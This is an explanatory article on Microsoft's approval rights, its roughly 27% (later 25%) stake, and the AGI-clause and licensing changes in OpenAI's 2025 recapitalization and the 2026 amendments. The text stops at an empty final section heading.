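# Microsoft's stake and role in OpenAI's 2025 recapitalization

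## Why OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent

OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval for its recapitalization, completed on October 28, 2025, under a right that Microsoft first obtained in 2019. The recapitalization turned OpenAI's for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' interests. Investors exchanged their capped claims on the old arm's profits for ordinary shares, and Microsoft received about 27% of the new company. The nonprofit parent renamed itself the OpenAI Foundation and kept formal control.

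Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015 to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the public's benefit. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). By 2017 the founders feared that donations would never pay for it. Musk left the board in February 2018, and in March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, beneath the nonprofit. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers set out this history in a January 2026 order in Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, published online as FindLaw's *Elon Musk, et al. v. Samuel Altman, et al*. Jurors found that Musk had sued too late, The American Lawyer's *Litigators of the Week* (2026) reported. According to the order, after announcing the subsidiary OpenAI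 moved all its employees, and "substantially all" of the intellectual property developed at the nonprofit, into it. Anyone with a say over the subsidiary's structure therefore had influence over nearly everything OpenAI had built.

The subsidiary existed because Microsoft and other backers wanted a return. They were unwilling to donate billions, as Fortune (2025) explained, so OpenAI offered them a share of future profits up to a limit, called the profit cap. OpenAI set the cap separately for each investment, as a multiple of the money put in. Under a cap of ten times, for example, an investor of $1 million could receive at most $10 million. Money above all the caps was to go to the nonprofit. The investors had no vote on how OpenAI's managers ran the business.

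Microsoft was by far OpenAI's largest investor. It put in $1 billion in July 2019, $2 billion in March 2021 (which neither company made public until 2023), $10 billion in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, and $750 million in late 2024, for a total of $13.75 billion. In return, Microsoft received a commercial license to OpenAI's technology and, for years, the exclusive right to supply the company's computing power.

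### The Major Decisions right

The veto became public through Musk's lawsuit. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reviewed more than 200 documents from the case and found an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 describing what Microsoft would get for its first $1 billion. Besides the license and the cloud business, Microsoft would get the power to approve or reject "Major Decisions", a category that covered merging, dissolving or restructuring the company and paying money out to its partners.

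OpenAI LP was a limited partnership, in which a general partner runs the business while limited partners supply money and stay out of management. Under the partnership agreement, a Major Decision needed the approval of a majority of the limited partners, counted by dollars contributed. Microsoft had contributed about 85% of the dollars, so it could block or approve a Major Decision in that vote even if every other limited partner disagreed.

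On paper, Microsoft's Major Decisions rights were ordinary investor rights. Michael Wetter, a corporate development executive at Microsoft, testified at the trial in May 2026 that all the limited partners had them, according to Lopatto (2026), who covered the hearing for The Verge. She thought Musk's lawyers were unwise to attack Microsoft over these rights, because Microsoft had supplied over 90% of the early investment and received less control than Musk had once wanted for a smaller investment. But the partners held the rights in proportion to their contributions, so in practice they belonged to Microsoft, the largest contributor. GeekWire reported that Wetter acknowledged under cross-examination that Microsoft had at one point supplied 98% of the for-profit entity's capital and held effective approval rights over major corporate transactions.

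OpenAI Global, LLC replaced the 2019 partnership in 2023, and Microsoft and OpenAI had rewritten their agreements twice by the time OpenAI wanted to restructure. GeekWire traces Microsoft's veto to the 2019 agreement but does not trace it through the rewrites. *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a decision by Britain's merger regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, is the best public evidence of what survived. The regulator found that, under the 2023 agreement, investors could vote only on matters related to "typical financial investor protections". OpenAI GP LLC, which the nonprofit wholly owned, managed everything else. The decision then adds that Microsoft "does however enjoy a right", but the regulator redacted the rest of the sentence for commercial confidentiality.

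According to a footnote to the decision, OpenAI told the regulator in October 2024 that Microsoft had an incentive to use something (again blacked out) as leverage over the proposed restructuring, in order to gain influence over OpenAI. The regulator replied that the redacted item was a type of financial investor protection, and that the way Microsoft "may have used this right" was consistent with a high degree of influence. This was almost certainly an approval right over structural changes, though the public text does not show whether it was still a vote weighted by contributions or had become a right in Microsoft's own name. Wetter testified in his deposition that Microsoft's approval rights covered a recapitalization of the for-profit entity into a public benefit corporation, which leaves little doubt about their reach.

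He also testified that Microsoft had "Zero voting rights" and "no role". The two answers concern different powers. Microsoft had no formal say in who ran OpenAI, but it could stop OpenAI from changing its structure. It had no seat on the board of the nonprofit, which ran OpenAI through OpenAI GP LLC. The 2019 and 2021 agreements gave it the right to appoint a director, but it never did, and the 2023 agreements left that right out. When the board dismissed Altman as chief executive in November 2023, Microsoft got less than an hour's notice before the public announcement.

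Under British merger law, a company that can block another's plans may have "material influence" over it, but control requires the ability to determine those plans. The Competition and Markets Authority concluded in March 2025 that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI but did not control it. Microsoft's veto seems to fit the same description, since it let Microsoft refuse a restructuring but not design and impose one.

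Wetter said at trial that Microsoft had never rejected an approval request. This is weaker evidence of a passive investor than it sounds, because a company that needs a partner's approval will usually settle terms before it formally asks, leaving the partner nothing to reject. OpenAI and Microsoft spent most of 2025 settling terms.

### The negotiation

Altman shared restructuring plans with Microsoft as early as February 2022, according to the court order on FindLaw, to deal with what he called the challenges of an "unusual structure" in which a nonprofit controlled a commercial company. By the autumn of 2024 the two companies were at odds over restructuring. In December 2023 OpenAI had assured the British regulator that Microsoft had neither control nor material influence over it. In September 2024 it changed its account, describing Microsoft's position in relation to "five critical inputs"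 and giving examples of how Microsoft had used these potential levers. These complaints deserve some discount, because OpenAI was about to need Microsoft's consent and had an interest in making Microsoft look overbearing. Even so, OpenAI was telling a regulator about Microsoft's leverage over the restructuring two months before it announced the plan to the public.

On December 27, 2024, OpenAI announced a plan, known internally as Project Watershed, to turn its for-profit arm into a Delaware public benefit corporation with ordinary stock, so that it could raise capital on more conventional terms. The nonprofit would receive shares in the new corporation. The original plan would also have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the company, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025). On May 5, 2025, OpenAI dropped that part and said the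 nonprofit would stay in control, which helped it win over the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

It did much less to resolve the dispute with Microsoft. OpenAI still planned to replace capped profit claims with shares, which was a structural change regardless of who controlled the company afterwards. Microsoft also did not know what it would get. The British regulator had noted in March that the size of Microsoft's interest in the new corporation and the rights attached to it were uncertain.

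The quarrel became public in June, when Reuters' *OpenAI executives have discussed accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behavior, WSJ reports* (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal story that OpenAI's executives had talked about accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive conduct during the partnership. The effort could have included a public campaign and a request that federal regulators review the contract for antitrust violations. ITPro's *OpenAI considered accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behavior* treated the idea as a negotiating tactic. Both accounts rest on the Journal's unnamed sources, so they amount to one report, and it describes a discussion, with no complaint filed. The report is still quite believable, given what OpenAI had told the British regulator nine months earlier.

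OpenAI had good reason to be impatient because a large financing led by SoftBank, the Japanese investment firm, depended on the recapitalization closing by the end of 2025. OpenAI's documents call this financing Project Sakura. GeekWire reported that OpenAI could not get the funding without converting, and could not convert without Microsoft. Reports differ on how much money was at stake. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Microsoft reach an understanding over ongoing contract negotiations*, citing Reuters, gave $10 billion of SoftBank money as contingent on a deal with Microsoft within the year, while SiliconANGLE gave $22.5 billion as contingent on the restructuring. The smaller figure may be the part that SoftBank could withdraw, and the larger one the whole payment still due. Either sum mattered to OpenAI, which had just committed to buying $300 billion of computing power from Oracle. Other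 investors, including the venture firm Thrive, had set the same condition, according to Nolan (2025), in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*.

Delay was also risky for Microsoft. Its existing contract ran only to 2030, and under the AGI clause, a declaration by OpenAI's board that it had reached AGI would have cut Microsoft off from later models. Nolan reports that Microsoft worried OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely by pointing to some high-performing model as the milestone. While the old contract stood, any strong new model could have prompted such a declaration. An outright refusal would also have hurt Microsoft by depriving OpenAI of money, since Microsoft had invested over $13 billion in the company and counted it among its major cloud customers.

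OpenAI's risk was more pressing because it had a deadline of December 31, while Microsoft's depended on a declaration that OpenAI might make next year or never. That difference favored Microsoft in the negotiations. Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Get 27% of OpenAI, Access to AI Models Until 2032* is consistent with this, describing Microsoft as the biggest holdout among OpenAI's investors. But Microsoft could not wait indefinitely, because it could use its veto to get the AGI clause rewritten only while OpenAI still wanted the recapitalization enough to agree to the change.

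On September 11, 2025, the two companies signed a memorandum of understanding. Their joint statement (OpenAI, 2025) gives no terms, saying only that the memorandum is non-binding and that the parties are working on a definitive agreement. According to the court record, the memorandum provided that Microsoft could convert its investments into an equity stake in the new corporation, and it set a 45-day timetable for final terms. A separate OpenAI statement that month also tied the memorandum to the future of the nonprofit, which would keep control and also hold shares.

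Microsoft had not yet given its consent, because the September memorandum was not binding. Tom's Hardware thought the AGI clause was probably still the main obstacle. The 45 days, counted as calendar days, ended on October 26, a little over two months before SoftBank's deadline. That left room for the talks to overrun, which they did by two days.

The agreement announced on October 28 was binding. The companies put Microsoft's consent first in their joint announcement, writing that Microsoft "supports the OpenAI board moving forward" with the public benefit corporation and the recapitalization (OpenAI, 2025). The transaction closed the same day. The attorneys general of Delaware and California indicated that they would not block it, and SoftBank had reportedly approved its payment a few days earlier.

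The new structure is simpler than the one it replaced. Previously, according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, the nonprofit owned OpenAI GP LLC, which controlled the capped-profit company, OpenAI Global, LLC. A separate holding company pooled the interests of the nonprofit, employees and other investors and owned most of OpenAI Global, while Microsoft had a minority economic interest. Since October 28, the two main bodies have been the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The Foundation controls the company, according to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*. It is a minority shareholder, with a slightly smaller stake than Microsoft's.

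## How the shares were divided between Microsoft and the nonprofit

### What Microsoft gave up

Microsoft's shares in OpenAI Group PBC replaced three claims on future profits, each with its own cap. According to the January 2026 court order on FindLaw, Microsoft could receive at most $20 billion for the $1 billion it invested in 2019, $12 billion for the $2 billion it invested in 2021, and $60 billion for the $10 billion it invested in 2023. The $60 billion cap would rise by 20% a year starting in January 2025. Before any increases, the caps totaled $92 billion. The order gives no cap for the $750 million that Microsoft added in late 2024.

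These caps are 20, 6 and 6 times the money invested. They are much lower than the cap of 100 times that accounts of OpenAI's old structure often mention, which did not apply to Microsoft. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* and the Astral Codex Ten blog post *OpenAI Nonprofit Buyout* both mention the 100-times cap.

The $92 billion figure also appears in a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board from Brad Smith, the company's president. The jury in Musk's lawsuit saw the memo in May 2026. The figure is exactly the sum of the three caps, so it was almost certainly the most that Microsoft could make, although The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM.’* describes it as a projected return.

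In a July 2019 email to colleagues that GeekWire published, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, doubted that the limit was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic", because nine in ten public companies were smaller than the cap. She expected Microsoft to earn far more by selling cloud services to OpenAI if OpenAI succeeded. By late 2025 investors were valuing OpenAI at $500 billion, which made the $92 billion limit on Microsoft, its largest investor, quite constraining.

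The nonprofit would receive its share last, after profits paid to others reached an overall cap that an OpenAI representative testified was "north of $250 billion." The order links this figure to the 2019 partnership. If it dates from then, Microsoft's two later investments raised the cap by $72 billion.

### How Microsoft's share became 27%, and then 25%

To exchange a capped claim for shares, the two sides had to agree what fraction of the company the claim was worth, which depended on the company's total value. Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, estimated that value at $122 billion to $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, advising OpenAI, estimated it at $353 billion.

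A low valuation helps the holder of a capped claim, which may explain why Microsoft's bank gave the lower number. A claim that can pay at most $92 billion could be 61% of a company worth $150 billion, but only 26% of one worth $353 billion. The real calculation must have been more complicated, since a possible $92 billion in the future is worth less than $92 billion today. GeekWire reports no formula linking the banks' estimates to the final split.

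The September memorandum gave Microsoft 32.5%. That share was worth $40 billion to $58 billion by Morgan Stanley's estimate and $115 billion by Goldman's. New investment, mainly from the SoftBank-led round, then reduced Microsoft's share to about 27%. OpenAI gives both percentages on an "as-converted" basis, which counts convertible instruments as if they had already become shares. The drop means that the new shares made up about a sixth of the enlarged company.

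At a company value of $500 billion, Microsoft's 27% was worth $135 billion, more than its old claims could have paid at the time. If the first 20% increase took effect in January 2025, the three caps on those claims totaled $104 billion when the deal closed and would not have passed $135 billion until January 2027. Even then, Microsoft could have collected this only from OpenAI's profits, and OpenAI was losing money. Microsoft recorded $4.8 billion of net losses on its OpenAI investments in the year to June 2025.

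OpenAI raised more capital in 2026, and Microsoft reported a stake of approximately 25% in its annual report for the year to June 30, 2026. Although its percentage fell, Microsoft recorded $6.5 billion of net gains on OpenAI for the year, mostly a "dilution gain" from the recapitalization. Such a gain arises when a company issues new shares for more than the book value of the existing ones. Earlier holders then own a smaller percentage of the company, but their portion of its book value is larger.

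The market value of the stake rose much faster. At the $852 billion valuation that The Next Web gave in May 2026, 25% was worth $213 billion. In November OpenAI reportedly raised another $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). At that valuation, 25% would be worth about $313 billion. The November funding would have reduced Microsoft's stake by only about 0.2 percentage points.

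Microsoft states in its filing that its "liquidation rights and priorities" differ from its ownership interest, so its stake may not work like ordinary shares. If OpenAI closed down and paid out its assets, Microsoft would not necessarily get 25% of them.

### The nonprofit's 26% and its warrant

The OpenAI Foundation received about 26% of the new company, worth $130 billion at the time. Employees and other investors held the remaining 47% or so, according to Transformer. Microsoft's filing does not give the Foundation's current percentage. If the 2026 share issues diluted the Foundation in the same proportion as Microsoft, its stake is now about 24%. In May 2026, The Next Web reported 27% for Microsoft and 26% for the Foundation, but it appears to have repeated the October 2025 figures.

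The Foundation also holds a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold within 15 years, from $500 billion to over $5 trillion. Transformer pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many shares the warrant would provide.

A later valuation gives a rough idea of the warrant's size. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), the Foundation held $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to OpenAI shares at the end of 2025. Those rights are presumably the warrant. A warrant's value depends on how much it would pay and how likely it is to pay. If OpenAI had a one-in-ten chance of passing the tenfold mark, $26.8 billion would imply shares worth at least $268 billion in that event, and more once the valuer discounted for the wait. If the chance was higher, the warrant covers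 fewer shares.

With $167 billion, the Foundation is the largest charity in the United States, according to a New York Times story quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Nearly all of that value is unrealized. The Foundation gave about $41 million in grants during 2025.

OpenAI has said that the Foundation is "positioned to be the single largest long-term beneficiary" of its success. This is false if only shares are counted, because Microsoft owns more, but it is defensible if the Foundation's warrant is included. If the Foundation still held 26% of the company at the end of 2025, its $140.2 billion of equity implies that the company was worth about $539 billion. Microsoft's 27% would then be worth about $146 billion, less than the Foundation's $167 billion with the warrant.

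### When the shares beat the capped claims

The table below compares Microsoft's 27% stake with the most its old claims could have paid. The third column uses the caps before any increase. The fourth adds five years of 20% growth to the 2023 cap, raising that cap to $149 billion and the total to $181 billion. The comparison assumes that OpenAI eventually pays out its whole value to its owners and that Microsoft's old claims would have paid their full caps.

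| Company value | 27% stake | Old claims, original caps | Old claims after five years' growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $300 billion | $81 billion | $92 billion | $181 billion |
| $500 billion | $135 billion | $92 billion | $181 billion |
| $1 trillion | $270 billion | $92 billion | $181 billion |
| $5 trillion | $1,350 billion | $92 billion | $181 billion |

Microsoft's stake is worth more than the original caps would have allowed it to receive if the company is worth more than about $341 billion. For the larger caps, that threshold is about $670 billion. At a company value of $300 billion, the stake is worth $11 billion less than the original caps and $100 billion less than the larger ones. At $5 trillion, it is worth well over $1 trillion more than either.

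Some of the table's omissions make the shares look too good. Later funding rounds have already diluted Microsoft's 27% stake. At 25%, the crossing points rise to $368 billion and about $725 billion. Microsoft's old claims may also have had priority over the nonprofit's if OpenAI did poorly, which is when priority is worth most.

Other omissions make the capped claims look more valuable than they were. The caps are maximum payouts, and Microsoft might have waited many years for the money. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a guaranteed payment of $92 billion in ten years is worth about $35 billion today. Other investors also had claims. If OpenAI had been worth only $300 billion, overall caps of $250 billion or more would have used up most or all of that value, and Microsoft would have received its full $92 billion only if the order of payment allowed it.

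The 20% annual increase in the cap is harder to assess. It is well above an ordinary discount rate, so waiting would have made the 2023 claim more valuable, provided that OpenAI eventually earned enough to pay it. The cap would have doubled in under four years. Over a long period, it would have limited Microsoft's return only if OpenAI grew faster than 20% a year. So far OpenAI has grown much faster. By November 2026, Microsoft's caps would have risen to about $118 billion, compared with a stake worth roughly $313 billion.

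### Whether the nonprofit got a fair share

A charity may not legally sell its assets for less than they are worth. Astral Codex Ten explains that the nonprofit's board therefore could not give the company away, even if every director wanted to. The nonprofit's old position was hard to value because it consisted largely of a claim on profits so large that nobody could be sure OpenAI would ever make them.

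Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI writer and one of the deal's harshest critics, argued shortly before it closed that a fair exchange would leave the nonprofit with over 50% of the shares. According to Transformer, he thought the nonprofit was selling its chance to share in the trillions the company could make if AGI goes well, and should not sell it cheaply.

A simple calculation shows why he might think so. Suppose the caps totaled $250 billion and everything above that went to the nonprofit. If OpenAI eventually paid out $300 billion, the nonprofit would have received $50 billion under the old terms, compared with $78 billion from a 26% stake. At $500 billion, it would have received $250 billion instead of $130 billion. At $5 trillion, it would have received $4.75 trillion instead of $1.3 trillion, not counting the warrant. The old terms are better for the nonprofit once total payouts exceed about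 $338 billion. The true caps were probably higher, which would raise that threshold.

Defenders of the deal reasonably reply to the $500 billion case that investors paid a price that assumed OpenAI would convert, and that some had made their investment conditional on it. According to Astral Codex Ten, the same was true of an earlier round at $157 billion. OpenAI would have been worth less under its old structure, so applying the old caps to the new valuation is misleading. With caps of $250 billion, the nonprofit's $130 billion of shares were worth more than its old claim if the unconverted company was worth less than $380 billion. Goldman's estimate, the higher of the two, was below that.

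This reply is weaker for very large outcomes, which matter most to the critics. Suppose OpenAI ends up worth either $300 billion or $5 trillion, and the caps grow to $1 trillion in total, an assumption that favors the deal. Under the old terms, the nonprofit gets nothing in the first case and $4 trillion in the second. With a 26% stake, it gets $78 billion or $1.3 trillion. The old terms have the higher expected value if the chance of the $5 trillion outcome exceeds about 3%. Counting the warrant at its $26.8 billion valuation raises that threshold to about 4%.

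The dispute depends mostly on how likely a huge success looked in October 2025. Anyone who put the chance at 1% could reasonably call the exchange generous to the nonprofit. But OpenAI's pitch to investors was more ambitious than that, and the warrant would be worth very little if nobody expected a tenfold rise. Mowshowitz's figure of 50% is hard to check without the full list of caps, but if one takes OpenAI's ambitions seriously, he seems right that the nonprofit gave up more than it received.

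The nonprofit could gain from the conversion despite holding a smaller share if the conversion made success much more likely. An Astral Codex Ten post illustrates how both sides can gain, using a hypothetical company worth $30 billion under awkward nonprofit control and $100 billion without it. If a buyer offers the nonprofit 40% of the shares, the nonprofit exchanges an asset worth $30 billion for shares worth $40 billion, and the buyer gets the other $60 billion for nothing. The post concerned an earlier plan to buy the nonprofit out, but the same reasoning applies to the recapitalization, because new capital can increase the company's value enough to compensate the nonprofit for a smaller share.

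Both sides gain in the example, but the buyer gains six times as much, and the larger total does not by itself make that division fair. In the $5 trillion case above, the nonprofit's payout falls from $4 trillion to $1.3 trillion. To make up the difference, the conversion would have to make that outcome about three times as likely. That is plausible if OpenAI would otherwise have run out of money, but much less plausible if it could have raised somewhat less money on somewhat worse terms. Selling uncapped shares to new investors also did not logically require lifting the caps on old investments, although Microsoft could refuse a restructuring that left its own caps in place.

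Microsoft took a risk by investing in OpenAI. In 2019 it could have lost its entire investment, and according to Satya Nadella's deposition, co-founder Bill Gates wanted the company to build its own AI instead. But Microsoft had already agreed to returns of up to 20 times its first investment and 6 times the next two. Those limits were high because of the risk, so the risk doesn't also justify giving Microsoft more than they allowed.

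Past investors gave somewhat more in return than critics claim. Microsoft gave up a claim that ranked ahead of the nonprofit's, and the cap on the largest part of that claim grew by 20% a year. If OpenAI had stalled at $300 billion, Microsoft might have regretted the exchange. Microsoft also gave its consent, which OpenAI urgently needed.

The remaining defense is that the price was negotiated. Altman said in his deposition that $500 billion was the "willing buyer-willing seller market price", and there is no strong reason to doubt that as a price for the whole company. But it is poor evidence about the split, because an investor buying new shares cares what fraction of the company it gets for its money and has little reason to care how Microsoft and the nonprofit divide the rest.

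The recapitalization also benefited employees and other investors. If OpenAI becomes enormously valuable, the profits that would once have gone to the nonprofit will go to all shareholders in proportion to their holdings. Microsoft held 27 percentage points of the 74% that did not go to the Foundation in October 2025, a little over a third, and employees and other investors held the rest.

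## What happened to the technology rights and the AGI clause

Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology may have mattered more to its business than its shares did. Anurag Rana, an analyst quoted by Bloomberg, said that keeping those rights through 2032 was "the most important aspect" of the October agreement for Microsoft, because it builds its Copilot products on models from OpenAI or its rival Anthropic. According to Piedmont Exedra (2026), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified at Musk's trial that access to the technology was central to Microsoft's willingness to invest. The license did not cover AGI until October 2025.

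### The original clause

When OpenAI announced Microsoft's first investment in July 2019, it said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison traced how the wording changed after that. OpenAI later explained on its website that "the board determines when we've attained AGI" and that Microsoft's licenses and other commercial terms apply only to technology from before that point (quoted in Fortune, 2024). If the nonprofit's board declared AGI, Microsoft would keep the older models but have no claim on the new system.

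Microsoft had broad rights to the older technology. Over its three main investments, it obtained the right to embed 20 of its own full-time employees and an exclusive license to develop commercial products from OpenAI's work, although OpenAI could also develop them.

The clause required a way to tell when AGI had been achieved, but the definition in OpenAI's charter, which refers to economically valuable work, is hard to apply. In 2023 the companies reportedly agreed on a financial test. The Information, a technology news outlet, described it in December 2024 from documents that OpenAI had given investors. Under the test, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could earn enough profit to pay its first backers, including Microsoft, the maximum they could receive, about $100 billion in total.

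Microsoft's own three caps added up to $92 billion, so the test looks like a way to keep Microsoft from losing the technology before the technology could repay it in full. A fairly ordinary system with enough paying customers might pass, which makes the test a strange measure of intelligence. It is also imprecise, because the reported wording requires only an ability to generate the profits and sets no period for doing so. The Decoder, an AI news site, pointed out that OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029. If a persuasive forecast was enough, OpenAI could have met the test quite soon, but earning the money first would have taken many years.

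Press accounts also conflict on how much the test mattered. Futurism, citing a Wall Street Journal story, described "sufficient AGI", the profit-based version, as something OpenAI could declare in addition to ordinary AGI. One of The Information's sources said Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it counted as AGI. If that source was right, the clause posed very little risk to Microsoft, because its contract ran only to 2030. That is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's push in 2025 to have the clause removed, which OODA Loop summarized from the Journal's reporting.

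OpenAI had leverage because it could declare AGI first and leave Microsoft to dispute it. According to the Journal, Altman and other OpenAI executives believed they were close to being able to declare AGI, while Nadella doubted that anyone could reach such a benchmark. OpenAI's executives had reportedly discussed basing the declaration on a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. Microsoft could have sued, but its access to new models would have been in doubt until the case ended.

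Some Microsoft executives had never wanted the clause, which they considered "arbitrary and unenforceable", but Microsoft accepted it in 2019 because it was so far behind in AI. Microsoft still bargained over the clause in 2025, which suggests it was not confident that the clause was unenforceable. OpenAI could therefore get something in return for changing it, even if a court would eventually have thrown it out.

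### The October agreement

The October agreement replaced the single cutoff at AGI with several different ones. OpenAI's published summary of the terms separates the exclusivity of Microsoft's license from its length. The license stayed exclusive until AGI, and until then only Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, could offer OpenAI's API, which developers use to build OpenAI's models into their own software.

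Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products ran through 2032 and now covered models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails" that the companies did not describe. If OpenAI reached AGI in 2029, for example, it could start licensing its models to Microsoft's competitors, but Microsoft would continue to receive them for three more years.

Microsoft's rights to research IP, the confidential methods used to develop models, would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first. Research IP does not generally include model architectures, the code for running and fine-tuning models, or their weights (the learned numbers in a trained model), so Microsoft kept its rights to those. But it does include models that OpenAI intends only for research or internal use. Once the panel had verified AGI, OpenAI could therefore apparently have kept an AGI system from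 Microsoft by never releasing it. This preserved a small part of the original clause, though OpenAI could use it only by giving up sales of that system.

OpenAI would also keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue, 20% according to Bloomberg's sources, until the panel verified AGI, but could spread the payments over a longer period. This gave OpenAI a strong financial reason to want AGI verified. If its revenue were $100 billion a year, verification would save OpenAI $20 billion a year and cost Microsoft the same amount.

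The panel's membership matters because so much money is at stake. OpenAI could no longer declare AGI on its own, but under the published terms it still starts the process, and the panel can only confirm or reject its declaration. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* reports that the companies did not disclose the panel's members or criteria, and that Altman and Nadella made clear in a joint podcast that they had no shared definition of AGI. An independent panel is still better than letting one interested party decide, but nobody outside the two companies can tell how independent it would be.

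According to The Decoder, Microsoft became free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, which the old contract had ruled out until 2030. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before OpenAI declared AGI, its models would be subject to thresholds on the amount of computing used in training. The companies described these thresholds as significantly larger than the systems then used to train leading models, so they would start to matter only as training runs grew. The Decoder called the thresholds strict, which seems wrong for 2025.

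OpenAI also committed to buying an additional $250 billion of Azure services, and in exchange Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing business. That right had required OpenAI to offer Microsoft the business before buying from other suppliers, such as Oracle. Soon afterwards Microsoft reported a $625 billion backlog of cloud orders, 45% of it (about $281 billion) from OpenAI, according to *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026). OpenAI was still losing money, and Foley noted that its share of the backlog worried some market watchers.

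The remaining changes mostly favored OpenAI. It could develop some products with other companies, although API products made this way had to stay on Azure. It could sell API access to US national security customers on any cloud. It could also release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, if the models met certain capability criteria. Microsoft's license no longer covered OpenAI's consumer hardware.

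### The April 2026 amendment

OpenAI's deals with other companies soon put the October terms under strain. On February 27, 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and partners, including Amazon, which planned to invest $50 billion. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, would also be the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing teams of AI agents. The same day, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that none of this changed the October terms (OpenAI, 2026). They said that Microsoft's license was still exclusive, and that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether OpenAI had achieved it had not changed. They added that the revenue share had always included revenue from OpenAI's partnerships with other cloud providers.

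It is unclear what that definition was. The reported 2023 test depended on the most that early investors could receive under their profit caps, which the recapitalization abolished. If the companies kept the test, they must have set the amount some other way.

The February statement also described Azure's exclusivity more narrowly than the October summary had, limiting it to "stateless" APIs, which keep no memory of earlier requests. Amazon was preparing to offer a "Stateful Runtime Environment", which helps developers manage the data that AI agents use, so the narrower wording was probably meant to allow for that product. Foley writes that Microsoft "made some noises" about disputing the Amazon deal but took no legal action.

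Two months later, the companies changed the terms after all. OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27 that Microsoft's license would still run through 2032 but no longer be exclusive, and that OpenAI could offer all its products on any cloud. Azure would still get new products first, unless Microsoft could not and chose not to support what they required. Microsoft would stop sharing revenue with OpenAI. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap.

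Willison and Foley concluded from the phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause was gone, and Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) interpreted it similarly. They are right about the payments, and there was no longer any exclusivity for AGI to end. But the companies did not mention research IP in April, so Microsoft's rights to it may still end early if the panel verifies AGI.

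Until the amendment in April, Microsoft was the only cloud provider that could offer OpenAI's API, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026). On the day the amendment was announced, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that the company's cloud customers would get OpenAI's models within weeks. Foley thought the amendment mainly approved what OpenAI was already doing with Amazon and Google. This understates the change, because Google was supplying computing power to run OpenAI's services and Amazon's distribution deal was for Frontier.

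The companies did not announce the size of the cap. In May, Reuters' *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38 billion, The Information reports* (2026) relayed the $38 billion figure, which The Information attributed to one person with knowledge of the arrangement. Reuters could not immediately verify the figure, which is plausible but unconfirmed. At a rate of 20%, OpenAI would reach that cap after $190 billion of revenue, or sooner if payments from before April count towards it.

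Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn* gives an estimate that the cap could save OpenAI $97 billion through 2030. That would require uncapped payments of $135 billion, which implies $675 billion of revenue in under five years if all the payments fall after April 2026. The estimate also assumes that uncapped payments would continue until 2030, although under the October agreement they would have stopped as soon as the panel verified AGI. In exchange for accepting the cap, Microsoft no longer faces the risk of the payments ending early. Because Microsoft owns about a quarter of OpenAI, its net loss is only about three-quarters of whatever OpenAI saves.

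*Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026), a report from July 28, 2026, almost certainly describes the April 2026 amendment rather than a new one. Malik wrote that the companies had revised their partnership "again", but he lists only terms that they had announced in April.

Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 30, 2026, a little over 7% of its total revenue, according to its *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report it files with US regulators. The figure combines the revenue share with Microsoft's other commercial arrangements with OpenAI, such as Azure sales. OpenAI still owed Microsoft $6.0 billion at the end of the year.

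Microsoft had by then paid in $11.9 billion of the $13.0 billion it had committed to invest (a total that appears to leave out the $750 million from late 2024). One year's revenue from OpenAI was therefore about twice Microsoft's cash investment, although Microsoft had to spend heavily on data centers to earn it. Amy Hood's 2019 expectation that cloud sales would be the main benefit looks sound. In recorded testimony at the trial, Michael Wetter gave a much lower figure, putting Microsoft's total revenue through the relationship at roughly $9.5 billion, Quartz (2026) reported. His total must cover a period that ended well before June 2026.

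### If OpenAI declared AGI in 2028

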